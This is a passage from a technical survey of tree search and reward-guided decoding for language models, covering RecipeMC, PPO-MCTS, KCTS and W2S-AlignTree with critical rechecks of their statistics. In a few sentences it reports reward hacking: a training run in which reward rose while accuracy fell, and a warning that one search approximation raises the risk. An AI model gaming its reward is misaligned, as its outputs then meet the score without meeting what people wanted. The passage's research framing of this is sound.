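A newer study may have the same problem. Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi (2026), in *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?*, generated recipes with eight open models, including Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. They report that all eight struggled to use the ingredients they had listed, and that some used less than 20% of them when adapting a dish to another country. But the study set the repetition penalty to 1.4, even higher than in the recipe baseline, so the weakness may come from the penalty rather than the models. Repeating the test with the penalty turned off would help distinguish the two.

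RecipeMC has the lowest perplexity of the generated texts in both tasks, but Taneja and colleagues don't name the model that measured it. A perplexity of 2.93 on real lists means a typical token had a probability of about one in three, so the model had probably been trained on recipes. It may well have been the fine-tuned GPT-2 itself, in which case the same model helped generate RecipeMC's text and then scored it. The researchers credit the low perplexity to the search's ability to look ahead and avoid bad continuations. A simpler explanation is that, with only 20 simulations, PUCT rarely visits tokens other than the few most probable. Running the same search with a constant reward would distinguish between the two explanations.

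The comparison also leaves out best-of-n, even though it could choose among a few hundred complete lists with less compute than the search.

### The Recipe Turing Test

The researchers then showed people a real text and a generated one for the same dish and asked which was generated. They used 50 recipes per method for each task. For ingredient lists, 147 evaluators answered ten questions each, and for instructions, 83 evaluators answered five each. The table shows how often the evaluators wrongly picked the real text.

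| Method | Ingredient lists | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 48.6% | 54.8% |
| Top-p, no repeated sequences | 47.2% | 51.9% |
| Top-p, repetition penalty | 50.4% | 35.6% |
| RecipeMC | 54.6% | 62.0% |

RecipeMC fooled people most often in both tasks, but its lead over the best baseline could easily be due to chance. The paper reports that neither lead is significant, with p-values of 0.128 for ingredient lists and 0.164 for instructions. Recalculating these values shows that they come from one-sided tests, which test only whether RecipeMC is better. The two-sided values are about 0.25 and 0.33.

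The paper makes the stronger claim that people found RecipeMC's texts more human-like than real recipes, with p = 0.042 for ingredient lists and p = 0.014 for instructions. These values are also one-sided. A two-sided test is more appropriate, because before the experiment it was at least as likely that people would spot the generated text. It gives about 0.085 and 0.028, so only the result for instructions passes the usual threshold of 0.05. That result narrowly fails if the threshold is halved to 0.025 to allow for testing two tasks.

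These calculations treat every answer as independent, but the 368 answers about RecipeMC's ingredient lists cover only 50 lists, about seven answers each. If a list contains an obvious blunder, everyone who judges it may notice. Evaluators also answered several questions each, and some may be better at the task than others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the uncertainty of grouped answers. In one reading test, where many questions shared a passage, the correct standard error was three times the one that assumed independence.

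The correction is probably smaller here. With m answers per group and a correlation of ρ between answers in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. A correlation of 0.1 within each recipe would raise the p-value for ingredient lists from 0.085 to about 0.18. The p-value for instructions, which have fewer than two answers per recipe, would rise only from 0.028 to about 0.035.

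The number of raters also matters. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) simulated studies of equally good systems and counted how often standard tests found a difference at the 5% level. The tests did so in about 40% of simulations when the same three people judged everything. With 60 people, the rate was only about three points above 5%. RecipeMC had more than 60 raters, so repeated judgments by the same person are a minor concern. Steen and Markert recommend mixed-effects models, which estimate differences between raters and between texts along with the difference between systems.

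A bigger problem is that the study was too small for its intended comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 54.6% and 50.4%, the researchers would have needed about 2,200 judgments of each method, but they had fewer than 400. For the instructions, they would have needed about 750 and had about 90. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that many human evaluations of language systems are too small to detect small differences. The only clear contrast in the table is that the repetition penalty made instructions easy to recognize as generated.

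### What fooling people measures

A perfect imitation of human recipes would fool people half the time. If the 62% is real, people could tell the two texts apart but more often took RecipeMC's for the human one, so RecipeMC again went past the human level. The researchers suggest that people liked that its recipes didn't repeat ingredients and gave their full names.

That fits the findings of Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), who asked 4,600 people in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* to tell human-written online profiles from generated ones. Readers correctly took repetition as a sign of machine writing, but they also relied on many useless or misleading signs. When the researchers selected generated profiles that matched readers' expectations, people judged 65.7% of them to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles humans had written. A reward that removes nearly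 all repetition could likewise make a recipe seem more human without making it any better to cook.

Untrained readers may not notice the faults that RecipeMC was built to fix. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test with recipes from RecipeNLG. Readers correctly judged whether a person or the model had written a recipe 55% of the time for GPT-2 and 50% for GPT-3, and they hardly agreed with each other. In a sample of their explanations across recipes, stories and news, they commented on form, such as spelling and style, nearly twice as often as on content. Such readers might well not notice that a recipe is missing its chicken. In the Recipe Turing Test, plain top-p sampling also scored close to 50%, although its lists repeat ingredients more than twice as often as real ones.

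Software could probably spot RecipeMC's lists from their low repetition alone. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito and Callison-Burch, 2019) likewise found that, with ordinary sampling methods, the settings that best fooled people left statistical oddities that a program could easily detect.

Taneja and colleagues conclude that users "preferred" RecipeMC's recipes, but they asked users only which recipe a machine had written, not which was better, and nobody cooked the recipes.

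### Writing a reward by hand

The easiest way to test a hand-written reward is to score real texts with it before running any search. For RecipeMC, this would have shown that good recipes lose points for a second use of butter and for "combine all ingredients". One simple fix would be for the repetition check to ignore the first repeat. The chicken soup with two onion entries would then score 1.0 instead of 0.72, and the soup without chicken would still score 0.70. The reward would also no longer push the search far below the 0.667 repeats of a real list.

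The weighted sum is also questionable, because a recipe that leaves out the chicken can make up for it with a tidy list. To avoid this problem, *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026), on controlling the plasma in a fusion device, replaces the plain sum with a smoothed minimum, so the controller gains only by improving whichever objective is currently worst. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) transforms each reward before adding them up, so that the sum behaves like a logical "and". This also worked with best-of-n, which involves no training.

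A minimum would not suit RecipeMC as it stands. The three chicken lists would score 0, 0.37 and 0, and so would every rollout that failed to reach the end marker, which early in a list is nearly all of them. The search would have nothing to go on. A gate is more practical, with the name check multiplying the other two:

reward = name · (0.45 · repetition + 0.25 · end)

The lists now score 0, 0.42 and 0.45, so a list without chicken scores 0 however tidy it is. The drawback is that all rollouts score 0 until one of them includes chicken. Verma's book *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends this kind of gate for training search agents. It describes a training run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and advises making the reward depend on a correct answer once a model starts to game a sum of several objectives.

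If a weighted sum is good enough, comparing texts is a better way to set the weights than guessing. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, fit the weights by asking a person to choose between pairs of invented outcomes. Each answer rules out the weights that contradict it, and the method picks the questions that shrink the remaining range fastest. For example, anyone who prefers a chicken soup recipe with a duplicated pepper line to one without chicken needs a name weight at least 0.86 times the repetition weight. A single question could have shown that RecipeMC's name weight of 0.30 is too low for this preference, given its repetition weight of 0.45.

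A check affects the search only when the candidates differ on it, so its weight alone doesn't determine its influence. Early in a list, the end check is 0 for nearly every rollout, and once chicken is on the list, the name check is 1 for every rollout. That leaves only the repetition check to guide the search for much of the list, which is probably one reason why repetition changed so much more than anything else. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) adjusts for how much each reward varies by dividing its weight by the reward's standard deviation, measured on a sample of the training data.

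Raising the weight on a quality may not improve that quality. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this by training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Three rewards that each emphasized some qualities over others led to worse results on every quality than a reward with no such emphasis. A larger Qwen model responded to the weights, but with side effects on the other qualities. Both experiments trained the models, and a search that leaves the model unchanged may respond more predictably to the weights.

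Adding a constant to a reward doesn't change which text is best, but it can change which text the search finds. RecipeMC's reward has a large constant part. Once chicken is on the list, every clean rollout that stops before the end scores 0.75, while untried tokens start at 0. If the leading token has a prior of 0.8, the search won't try any other token within 20 simulations unless the rollouts start to score lower. Subtracting 0.75 from every reward would keep the ranking of texts the same, but the search would then try a second token with a prior only slightly above 0.04. Starting untried tokens at their parent's value, as Liu and colleagues do, has much the same effect and doesn't require knowing the constant in advance.

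## Scoring unfinished text with value models, 2023

A tree search mostly scores unfinished text, but most learned reward functions are trained on finished text. Take the sentence "The first hour was so dull that I nearly left, but the ending made it my favorite film of the year", and suppose the search has only reached "but". A sentiment classifier trained on whole reviews scores the fragment as if the review ended there, perhaps at 0.05. Yet most continuations would be favorable. If nine in ten scored 0.95 and the tenth scored 0.05, the finished reviews would average 0.86.

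The search needs that average, and a value model learns to predict it:

V(fragment) = average of r(finished text) over the language model's continuations

Leblond and colleagues had trained a value network for translation, but the lack of a reference translation limited its use. In 2023, Liu and colleagues reused a value model that a training procedure had already produced.

### What reward models make of fragments

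A reward model is a network that scores how much people would like a response. It learns from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences probable, but the formula includes only the scores of complete responses. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model can therefore fit the preferences perfectly while assigning arbitrary scores to fragments. In their extreme case, every fragment scores zero until the last token, so a decoder that adds the reward at each step gets no guidance before then.

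The theorem describes how poorly training allows a reward model to score fragments, but real reward models do better. Rashid and colleagues tested ARGS, a method that adds a full-text reward model's score to the log-probability of each candidate token. When GPT-2 Large summarized Reddit posts, ARGS raised the summaries' average reward from −0.11 to 1.57, so the fragment scores must have carried some information. Training the reward model on fragments as well, each given the same label as the full response it came from, raised the average to 2.36. Best-of-10 reached 2.2 on this task and clearly beat both methods on dialogue. In English-to-German translation, ARGS lowered BLEU from 31.7 to 29.4 and the retrained model raised it to 33.2, but each figure is uncertain by about 3.5 points.

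Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained seven standard reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and measured how often they picked the preferred response. Their accuracy was 84% to 94% on complete responses but only 48% to 60%, close to chance, when they were given just the first half of each response.

Nikulkov then added two penalties to the training, one on the squared difference between the score at each token and the final score, and one on the squared difference between neighboring tokens' scores. Accuracy on half-responses rose to 88.9% for the largest model, with almost no change on complete ones. The two smallest models improved much less, to 63.5% and 57.6%. The largest model's gain shows that ordinary training had left information in the first halves unused, so the earlier low accuracy wasn't only because a first half may not reveal which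 response will turn out better.

The first penalty is smallest when the model predicts the average final score, so this training turns a reward model into a value model. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) objects to training on a single observed outcome per fragment, because a value should average over many possible continuations. With enough similar fragments, the single outcomes average out, but a long fragment usually occurs only once in the data.

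Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, raise a different concern about giving fragments the labels of whole responses. They used GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 in place of human judges to compare the fragments themselves. When the fragments were five tokens long, these judgments agreed with the labels less than 45% of the time. Some disagreement is inevitable because the judges rate the fragment as it stands, while the labels reflect the finished response. The review that stops at "but", for example, reads like a complaint but will probably end as praise. A search for good finished texts needs to predict how a fragment will turn out, but a model trained only on whole-response labels may learn accidental patterns.

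### Where to cut, and what to average

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* that ordinary reward models can judge fragments well if the text is cut in sensible places. Their method ends a segment where the language model becomes uncertain about the next token, which tends to happen at the start of a new idea. On a dataset of chatbot conversations, accuracy on these segments came close to accuracy on full responses, and their scores correlated more strongly with final scores than the scores of fixed-length pieces did. Arbitrary cuts make scores less reliable because, as *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) points out, a fragment that stops in the middle of a word can score below a worse one that stops cleanly.

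*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) also found, on 50 prompts, that the scores of fixed-size blocks predict the final score more accurately as the text grows. Part of this improvement is automatic, because a nearly finished text shares most of its tokens with the finished one. Neither result helps much with a search that builds its tree token by token, because such a search has to score nodes wherever the text stops.

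Rashid, Wu and colleagues, the first group of critics, also object to averaging in a later paper, *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025). In their example, the language model continues one opening in two equally likely ways, one earning a reward of 6 and the other −6, so the opening's value is 0. A second opening always leads to a reward of 4, so a value model prefers it, although the best text begins with the first. The objection applies to value models such as the one in Controlled Decoding, which learns from the base model's continuations. Rashid, Wu and colleagues also prove that their own 2024 remedy can make the same kind of mistake, because it depends on how often each opening leads to winning responses in the data.

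They propose scoring an opening by its best completion instead, so the first opening would be worth 6. This suits a decoder that can reliably find the good continuation. A decoder that samples from the language model will get −6 half the time, so the average is the right score for it. Tree search falls between the two. It can identify the good continuation once it searches past the point where the continuations diverge, but it may not visit the opening often enough to search that far. Taking a maximum also favors whichever continuation the model overrates, as it does in the backup step.

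On Reddit summaries, the new method scored 2.05, compared with 1.56 for the 2024 remedy and 1.15 for Controlled Decoding. It generated 100 summaries in 5 minutes instead of about 30 minutes, because its reward model scores every possible next token in one pass. The experiment changed both the network's output and its training target, so it doesn't show how much of the higher reward came from using the best completion.

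### The value model that PPO leaves behind

Liu and colleagues' method, PPO-MCTS, needs no separate training for its value model because it reuses the one trained during proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm widely used to train chatbots on people's preferences. The language model writes texts, a reward function scores them, and PPO raises the probability of tokens that led to a better result than expected. A value model, trained alongside the language model, estimates the expected result by predicting the reward still to come from each unfinished text. After training, developers usually keep the language model and discard the value model.

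The discarded network has two advantages over the reward function as a guide for search. It was trained on unfinished text, and its predictions reflect how this particular language model tends to continue. Liu and colleagues use it in a search without rollouts, with PUCT, the selection formula from AlphaGo Zero, and the PPO-trained language model as the prior.

PPO's reward also includes a penalty for drifting away from the original language model. For each token a, the penalty is β · log(p(a)/p₀(a)), where p is the probability after PPO training, p₀ is the probability before it, and β sets the strength. Averaged over the tokens that the trained model writes, the logarithm gives the KL divergence between the two models. The value model predicts the reward minus the penalties on tokens still to come, so the search has to subtract the penalties on tokens already in the tree. With the usual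 discount factor set to 1, the backup step computes

Q(a) = V̄(a) − β · log(p(a)/p₀(a))

V̄(a) is the average value found below token a. With β = 0.15, the setting for sentiment, a token whose probability PPO had raised from 0.1 to 0.4 would lose 0.15 · ln 4, or about 0.21. A token whose probability had fallen from 0.4 to 0.1 would gain the same amount. This term draws the search back towards the original model, countering the prior's pull towards the PPO-trained one.

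When the original model or the final value of β is no longer available, the search can use V̄(a) alone. Liu and colleagues used this approximation in their chatbot experiment, but they warn that it increases the risk of reward hacking, in which a text earns a high reward without being what people wanted.

### Starting from the parent's value

PPO's values can run into the tens, so if unvisited tokens start at zero, PUCT's exploration bonus can be too small to get them visited. Suppose every continuation is worth about 20, the exploration constant is 8, and the two most probable tokens have priors of 0.5 and 0.3. After one visit, the first token scores more than 20. The second has only its bonus of 8 × 0.3 × √N, where N is the parent's visit count, and doesn't overtake the first until N passes 72. With 50 simulations, the search never visits the second token, and the decoder emits the language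 model's most probable token.

If both tokens start at the parent's value of 20, that value cancels out when the search compares their scores. The leading token gets the first simulation. Before the second, it scores 22.8 and the other token scores 23.4, so the search tries the other token. The comparison depends first on the bonuses and later on differences between the values the search finds.

Without this change, the share of texts with the desired positive sentiment fell from 86.7% to 78.8%. Diversity fell much further, with the share of distinct two-word sequences dropping from 79% to 36%. Raising the exploration constant from 8 to 32 restored most of the diversity, but the share of positive texts dropped to 74.0%. A larger constant encourages exploration by giving the prior more weight, so it also makes the search less responsive to the values.

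### Sentiment, toxicity, questions and chat

The sentiment task was to write a positive continuation of a negative opening from a web text, or the reverse. The language model was GPT-2 Large, trained with PPO using a sentiment classifier as the reward. The search ran 50 simulations per token, for up to 20 tokens. Sampling directly from the PPO-trained model gave the desired sentiment 52.4% of the time when the target was positive and 65.3% when it was negative. The search raised these figures to 86.7% and 91.1%.

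Liu and colleagues say that the search preserved fluency, diversity and topicality. The automatic measures support the first two claims. Perplexity fell slightly, from 3.57 to 3.42 for positive targets, and the share of distinct two-word sequences fell only from 82% to 79%. Human raters compared pairs of texts, which they could call equal, and their judgments were more mixed.

| Target | Which text is better? | PPO | Search |
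|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Closer to desired sentiment | 27% | 49% |
| Positive | More fluent | 37% | 50% |
| Positive | More topical | 44% | 37% |
| Negative | Closer to desired sentiment | 29% | 47% |
| Negative | More fluent | 44% | 34% |
| Negative | More topical | 50% | 30% |

The raters also found that the search improved sentiment, but by a smaller margin than the classifier suggests. For negative targets, they more often judged plain PPO's text more topical (50% to 30%) and more fluent (44% to 34%). Each target had 200 comparisons. If these are independent, chance would produce a topicality gap that large only about twice in a thousand experiments, while the fluency gap could well be luck. The loss of topicality makes sense, because it is easier to turn a cheerful opening negative within 20 tokens by changing the subject.

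In the toxicity experiment, GPT-2 Large continued prompts that tend to draw out offensive text, and Perspective API, a service that rates toxicity, supplied the reward. The toxicity score of the worst of 25 continuations, averaged over prompts, fell from 0.188 to 0.124 with 20 simulations per token. Raters found the search's text less toxic in 27% of comparisons and plain PPO's in 19%, and saw no difference in most pairs. They preferred each method's fluency in 43% of comparisons, but here they favored the search on topicality, 45% to 37%.

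The other two gains were small. In the question-answering task, one model wrote a statement of commonsense knowledge to help another answer a multiple-choice question. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 55.07% without a statement, 58.69% with statements sampled from the PPO-trained model, and 59.11% with statements produced by the search. Liu and colleagues describe this as a 12% increase in the usefulness of the knowledge, because the gain over 55.07% rose from 3.62 to 4.04 percentage points. The difference is about four more correct answers per thousand questions.

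The chatbot experiment used LLaMA-7B, trained to be helpful and harmless. The search raised the average reward from 1.718 to 1.753 and the win rate with human raters by five percentage points. With 20 simulations per token, it needed roughly 40 times the computation of ordinary decoding.

### Separating the value model from the search

Most of the follow-up experiments used the positive-sentiment task.

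| Method | Desired sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, sampling | 52.4% | 3.57 |
| Best-of-50, chosen by value model | 51.5% | 3.56 |
| Best-of-50, chosen by reward model | 72.2% | 3.58 |
| One-step choice by value model | 62.5% | 4.94 |
| Search with reward model | 81.0% | 3.80 |
| Search with value model | 86.7% | 3.42 |
| PPO with five times as many steps | 75.5% | 3.87 |
| PPO with ten times as many steps | 86.3% | 4.12 |
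| PPO with five times as many steps, plus search | 96.2% | 3.72 |

Replacing the value model with the reward model lowered success by 5.7 points and raised perplexity, but the search still kept about five sixths of the improvement over sampling. The reward model may have been unusually good at scoring fragments because it was trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which labels phrases as well as whole sentences. It had no such advantage on the chatbot task, where searching with it gave an average reward of 1.700, slightly below the 1.718 of plain PPO, even though the same model measured the result.

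The one-step alternative scores the ten most probable tokens with the value model and samples from a distribution based on those scores alone. Its high perplexity is unsurprising, since the language model's probabilities are used only to choose the ten tokens. Because the method considers so few tokens, a search with ten simulations is a fairer comparison than one with 50. The ten-simulation search reached between 62.6% and 84.2%, depending on the temperatures, always with perplexity below 3. On the chatbot task, the one-step method cut the reward roughly in half, to 0.895.

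Longer PPO training is a more serious alternative to the search. After ten times as many training steps, plain sampling matched the search's success rate without extra computation per text. The search had lower perplexity, but human raters didn't compare the two, and low perplexity is an unreliable sign of good writing. Longer training is probably the better choice for someone who plans to generate a lot of text. Combining the two, by searching with the longer-trained model, gave the highest success rate.

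More simulations improved success at the expense of fluency. Liu and colleagues always set the number of candidate tokens equal to the number of simulations:

| Simulations and candidates | Desired sentiment | Perplexity | Distinct two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.1% | 2.22 | 4% |
| 10 | 79.0% | 2.85 | 71% |
| 20 | 82.9% | 3.08 | 75% |
| 50 | 86.7% | 3.42 | 79% |

The first row is greedy decoding, because with one candidate there is nothing to search. It beats ordinary sampling by nearly 12 points, about a third of the search's headline gain, without a value model, but it produces the same continuation every time. Search with S simulations slows decoding by a factor of about 2S, or roughly 100 in the last row. Flattening the priors takes much less compute. At 10 simulations, raising their temperature from 1 to 2 lifted success from 62.6% to 79.0%, a larger gain than going from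 10 simulations to 50.

### Why did best-of-50 gain nothing?

In the strangest result, choosing the best of 50 samples with the value model did no better than taking one at random. The same model guided the search very well, and a finished text ought to be easier to judge than a fragment. Liu and colleagues don't explain the result, but their appendix contains a possible clue. PPO trains the value model on the states before each token, but never trains it to match the reward once the text is complete. Best-of-50 uses the model only on complete texts, while the search mostly uses it earlier.

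That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a network that scores a text well after 19 tokens should not become useless after 20. The result with the reward model is also surprisingly low. If the same classifier selected and evaluated the samples, best-of-50 could fail only when all 50 samples were negative. A success rate of 72.2% would mean that this happened for more than a quarter of the prompts, even though 52.4% of samples were positive on average. Perhaps the selection and the final evaluation used different classifiers, or different parts of the text.

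The main results compare the search only with best-of-n when the value model chooses the output, which makes best-of-n look weaker than it is. When the reward model chooses instead, the search's advantage shrinks from 35 points to about 15, and the search uses roughly twice the computation.

### Detecting the first unsupported claim

In *KCTS* (October 2023), Choi, Fang and colleagues trained a scorer for unfinished text without reinforcement learning. They wanted a language model to answer from a given reference passage without adding claims of its own. They used Flan-T5-XL, a Google model with 3 billion parameters, and left its weights unchanged.

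A common way to train a classifier on fragments is to cut responses at random and keep the original label, but this can mislabel accurate text. If the passage says only that a bridge opened in 1932, the response "The bridge opened in 1932 and cost six million pounds" is unsupported. Cutting it could produce "The bridge opened in 1932", which is accurate but would still be labeled unsupported. Giving every token the label of the whole response has the same fault. The KCTS detector, RIPA, instead learns to mark tokens as supported before the first unsupported one, here "cost", and as unsupported from there on.

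Few datasets mark where an error begins, so Choi and colleagues made their own examples. In some, they replaced the reference passage with an unrelated one, making the whole response unsupported. In others, they cut a real response at a random point and had the language model continue it from the wrong passage, using a high temperature to encourage invention. They labeled only the continuation as unsupported. These labels are noisy because some continuations will be accurate by chance. In the dialogue data, an automatic evaluator's score for agreement with the passage fell only from 0.95 to 0.63.

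RIPA detects whether an error has already happened, so strictly speaking it is not a value model. It counts "The bridge opened in 1932 and" as supported even if the language model is about to invent a price, while a value model would learn to score that text lower. RIPA is still useful because later text can't remove an unsupported claim, and the search can discover a coming error by extending the branch.

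The search closely follows PPL-MCTS, with 50 simulations per token and no rollouts. Choi and colleagues also used RIPA in a one-step method, KWD, which reweights the 50 most probable tokens without building a tree. Including KWD and older baselines in the comparison separates the effect of the detector from that of the search. The table gives automatic scores out of 100 for how well dialogue responses agree with the passage and how well news summaries agree with the article.

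| Training of the detector | Dialogue, one step | Dialogue, search | Summaries, one step | Summaries, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cuts | 83.5 | 83.9 | 90.6 | 94.3 |
| First unsupported token (RIPA) | 87.9 | 91.8 | 96.6 | 96.0 |

Without guidance, the model scored 75.7 on dialogue and 86.0 on summaries. The better detector helped in every comparison. Adding the search to RIPA raised the dialogue score by four points but slightly lowered the score on summaries, where one-step guidance was enough.

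On dialogue, the search also lowered the automatic naturalness score from 71.7 to 62.3, whereas KWD scored 70.3. Human raters, however, found KCTS more fluent than the unguided model, giving it 2.92 against 2.64 on a scale from 1 to 3. They also rated its agreement with the passage higher, at 2.37 against 1.95, although ChatGPT reached 2.62 with no guidance. But two of the three raters co-wrote the paper. The raters also didn't score KWD, so their ratings can't show whether the tree search added anything to the detector.

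KCTS still made the kind of mistake it is designed to prevent. Given a passage about the sanitary processing of fish protein powder and a question about the powder's smell and taste, it generated the answer that the powder "has a good taste", which the passage did not mention.

Choi and colleagues also tried searching only at the start of a response and sampling the rest normally. Using search for only the first five tokens raised the dialogue score from 75.7 to 85.9, and using it for all 32 raised the score to 91.8. About a sixth of the search therefore produced more than 60% of the improvement, probably because a response that begins with facts from the passage tends to continue with them.

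## Larger models, longer steps and logical rules, 2024 to 2026

KCTS and PPO-MCTS choose one token at a time, mostly in texts of a few dozen tokens. A chat model's answer may be hundreds of tokens long, and scoring it may require a reward model as large as the chat model. Many later systems therefore search over longer steps, such as ten tokens, a sentence or an event in a story.

### What longer steps gain and lose

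Zhang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward*, give a formula for the time such a search takes. Let T be the length of the text, n the number of tokens per step, and N the number of continuations the search tries before each step:

time ≈ (T / n) · N · (n · t_d + 2 · t_c + t_r)

Here t_d is the time to generate one token, t_r the time to score a continuation, and t_c the time to send text between the machines that run the language model and the reward model. The total generation time is T · N · t_d, which doesn't depend on the step length n, so longer steps reduce only scoring and communication time. For a 200-token answer with 50 continuations per step, the program generates 10,000 tokens whether each step is one token or twenty, but the number of reward evaluations falls from 10,000 to 500.

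Longer steps also let the search cover more text at the same depth. A tree two steps deep covers two tokens if each step is one token, and 40 if each step is 20 tokens. Longer steps may also make the scores more reliable, because ordinary reward models score a fragment more accurately when it ends at a natural break.

The loss is in control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each token has a 5% chance of spoiling the text, that the scorer always notices, and that the program tries four candidates at every step. For a text of 100 tokens, each row below generates 400 tokens in total:

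| Step length | Reward evaluations | Chance of an unspoiled text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 400 | 99.9% |
| 20 tokens | 20 | 40% |
| 100 tokens (best-of-4) | 4 | 2% |

The program can only accept or reject a 20-token chunk as a whole, so one wrong word makes the chunk useless. Best-of-n is the extreme case because it treats the entire text as one step. Real scorers make more mistakes on short fragments, which reduces the advantage of short steps, so the best step length depends on the scorer.

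Chunks also limit what the tree can contain. A token search can create a child for each of the 50 most probable tokens. There are too many possible 20-token chunks to list, so the program samples a few, and the search can choose only from those. Zhang and colleagues add that sentences, equations and blocks of code make convenient steps in structured tasks, but that general text often has no obvious units.

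### DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempt

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, listed Monte Carlo tree search among the failed approaches in its 2025 paper on R1, a model trained to reason through mathematics and code. DeepSeek gave two main reasons. There are far more possible token sequences than possibilities in chess, and limiting how far each node could expand risked trapping the search in a mediocre region. The search also depended on a value model, which DeepSeek found hard to train to judge small steps. Zhang and colleagues cite the paper when they call efficiency the critical weakness of tree search with language models.

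DeepSeek obtained this result on reasoning tasks, where it mainly aimed to improve a model over repeated rounds of search and training. It accepted that search can help at decoding time if a good value model already exists. Soft requirements such as sentiment come much closer to meeting that condition, because a sentiment classifier is easy to obtain and the sentiment of a review usually shows within a few words. A half-finished proof is harder to judge, since its success may depend on a step that the model hasn't written yet.

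The objection about limiting expansion also applies here, because every token search in this literature cuts the candidates to a short list. The objection about value models applies to requirements that depend on the whole text. Judging a story's plot is more like judging a proof than judging whether a review is cheerful, so a value model for plots is probably also hard to train.

### The difference between two small models as a reward

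*W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) steers a language model using the difference between two versions of a smaller one, from before and after training on people's preferences. This avoids training a value model.

The reason this works lies in the target that preference training aims for, p(x) · exp(r(x)/β). Write p₀ for the small model before training and p* for an ideally trained version. For a response y,

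p*(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log(p*(y) / p₀(y)) + β · log Z

Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect how responses rank. Comparing the two versions of the model is therefore enough to recover the reward that explains their difference. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method, uses the same identity to train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model.

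Because a text's probability is a product over its tokens, the logarithm of the ratio is a sum over tokens. If training raised the probability of "wonderful" at some point in a review from 0.02 to 0.08, that word contributes ln 4, or 1.39. A word whose probability did not change contributes nothing, and one whose probability fell from 0.08 to 0.02 contributes −1.39.

The formula also works for unfinished text. Adding up the target over all the ways to complete a fragment f gives

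β · log(p*(f) / p₀(f)) = β · log(average of exp(r/β) over completions) − β · log Z

So the ratio for a fragment is a kind of value that predicts the rewards of the completed texts without a separately trained value model. Depending on β, it lies between the average reward and the best reward. In the earlier example, a risky opening leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and a safe one always leads to 4. The risky opening has a value of 1.7 with β = 10, which is below the safe one's 4, but 5.3 with β = 1, which is above it. Ding and colleagues trained their own small models with β = 0.1, which puts the value very close to the reward of the best completion.

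All this holds for an ideally trained small model steering itself. To justify steering a larger one, Ding and colleagues assume that both small distributions are proportional to the corresponding large ones raised to the same power α. The small model's log-ratio is then α times the large model's true reward plus a constant, so the two rank responses identically. This is a strong assumption, because a small model can't reliably score a correct answer above a wrong one if it hasn't learned the relevant facts. Ding and colleagues allow for an error term, which is harmless only if it stays small or affects all candidates about equally.

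### How W2S-AlignTree searches

The large model samples K chunks of L tokens from the selected node, and the small pair scores each one. The search then backs up the maximum score. To choose the next node it uses a variant of PUCT:

R(s) + c · P(s) · √N(parent) / (1 + N(s)) · (1 + w · H(s))

R(s) is the best score found below the node, N is the number of visits, and c and w are constants. P(s) is the geometric mean of the chunk's token probabilities, which keeps long chunks from getting tiny priors. H(s) is the entropy of the large model's next-token distribution, so the search explores more where the model is uncertain. The search covers the whole response in one run, and the program then collects finished responses from the most promising branches and returns the one with the highest log-ratio.

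When Llama-3-8B wrote positive film reviews, the full method scored 4.80 by backing up the maximum value among the children, compared with 3.29 when it backed up their average. Coulom's experiments in Go favored the average with few simulations, but those scores came from noisy random games. Here the log-ratio has no sampling noise, and the program needs only one good finished response, so low-scoring siblings don't matter. Removing the entropy term had a smaller effect, lowering the score to 4.57.

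### Results with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models

For reviews and summaries of Reddit posts, the small pair was GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. For instruction following, the pair was the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 with and without instruction training. The scores in the table come from separate reward models, and higher is better. Scales differ between tasks, so scores can only be compared within a row. Best-of-n used 16 samples for reviews and summaries.

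| Task and large model | Unguided | Best-of-n | Chunk beam search | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, GPT-2 XL | 1.51 | 3.63 | 4.35 | 4.50 |
| Reviews, Llama-3-8B | 2.25 | 3.98 | 4.53 | 4.78 |
| Summaries, Llama-3-8B | 1.57 | 1.43 | 1.89 | 2.19 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.56 | 1.95 | 2.08 | 2.02 |
| Instructions, Llama-3-8B | −9.15 | −10.40 | −9.53 | −7.56 |
| Instructions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | −3.45 | −2.19 | −1.44 | −1.96 |

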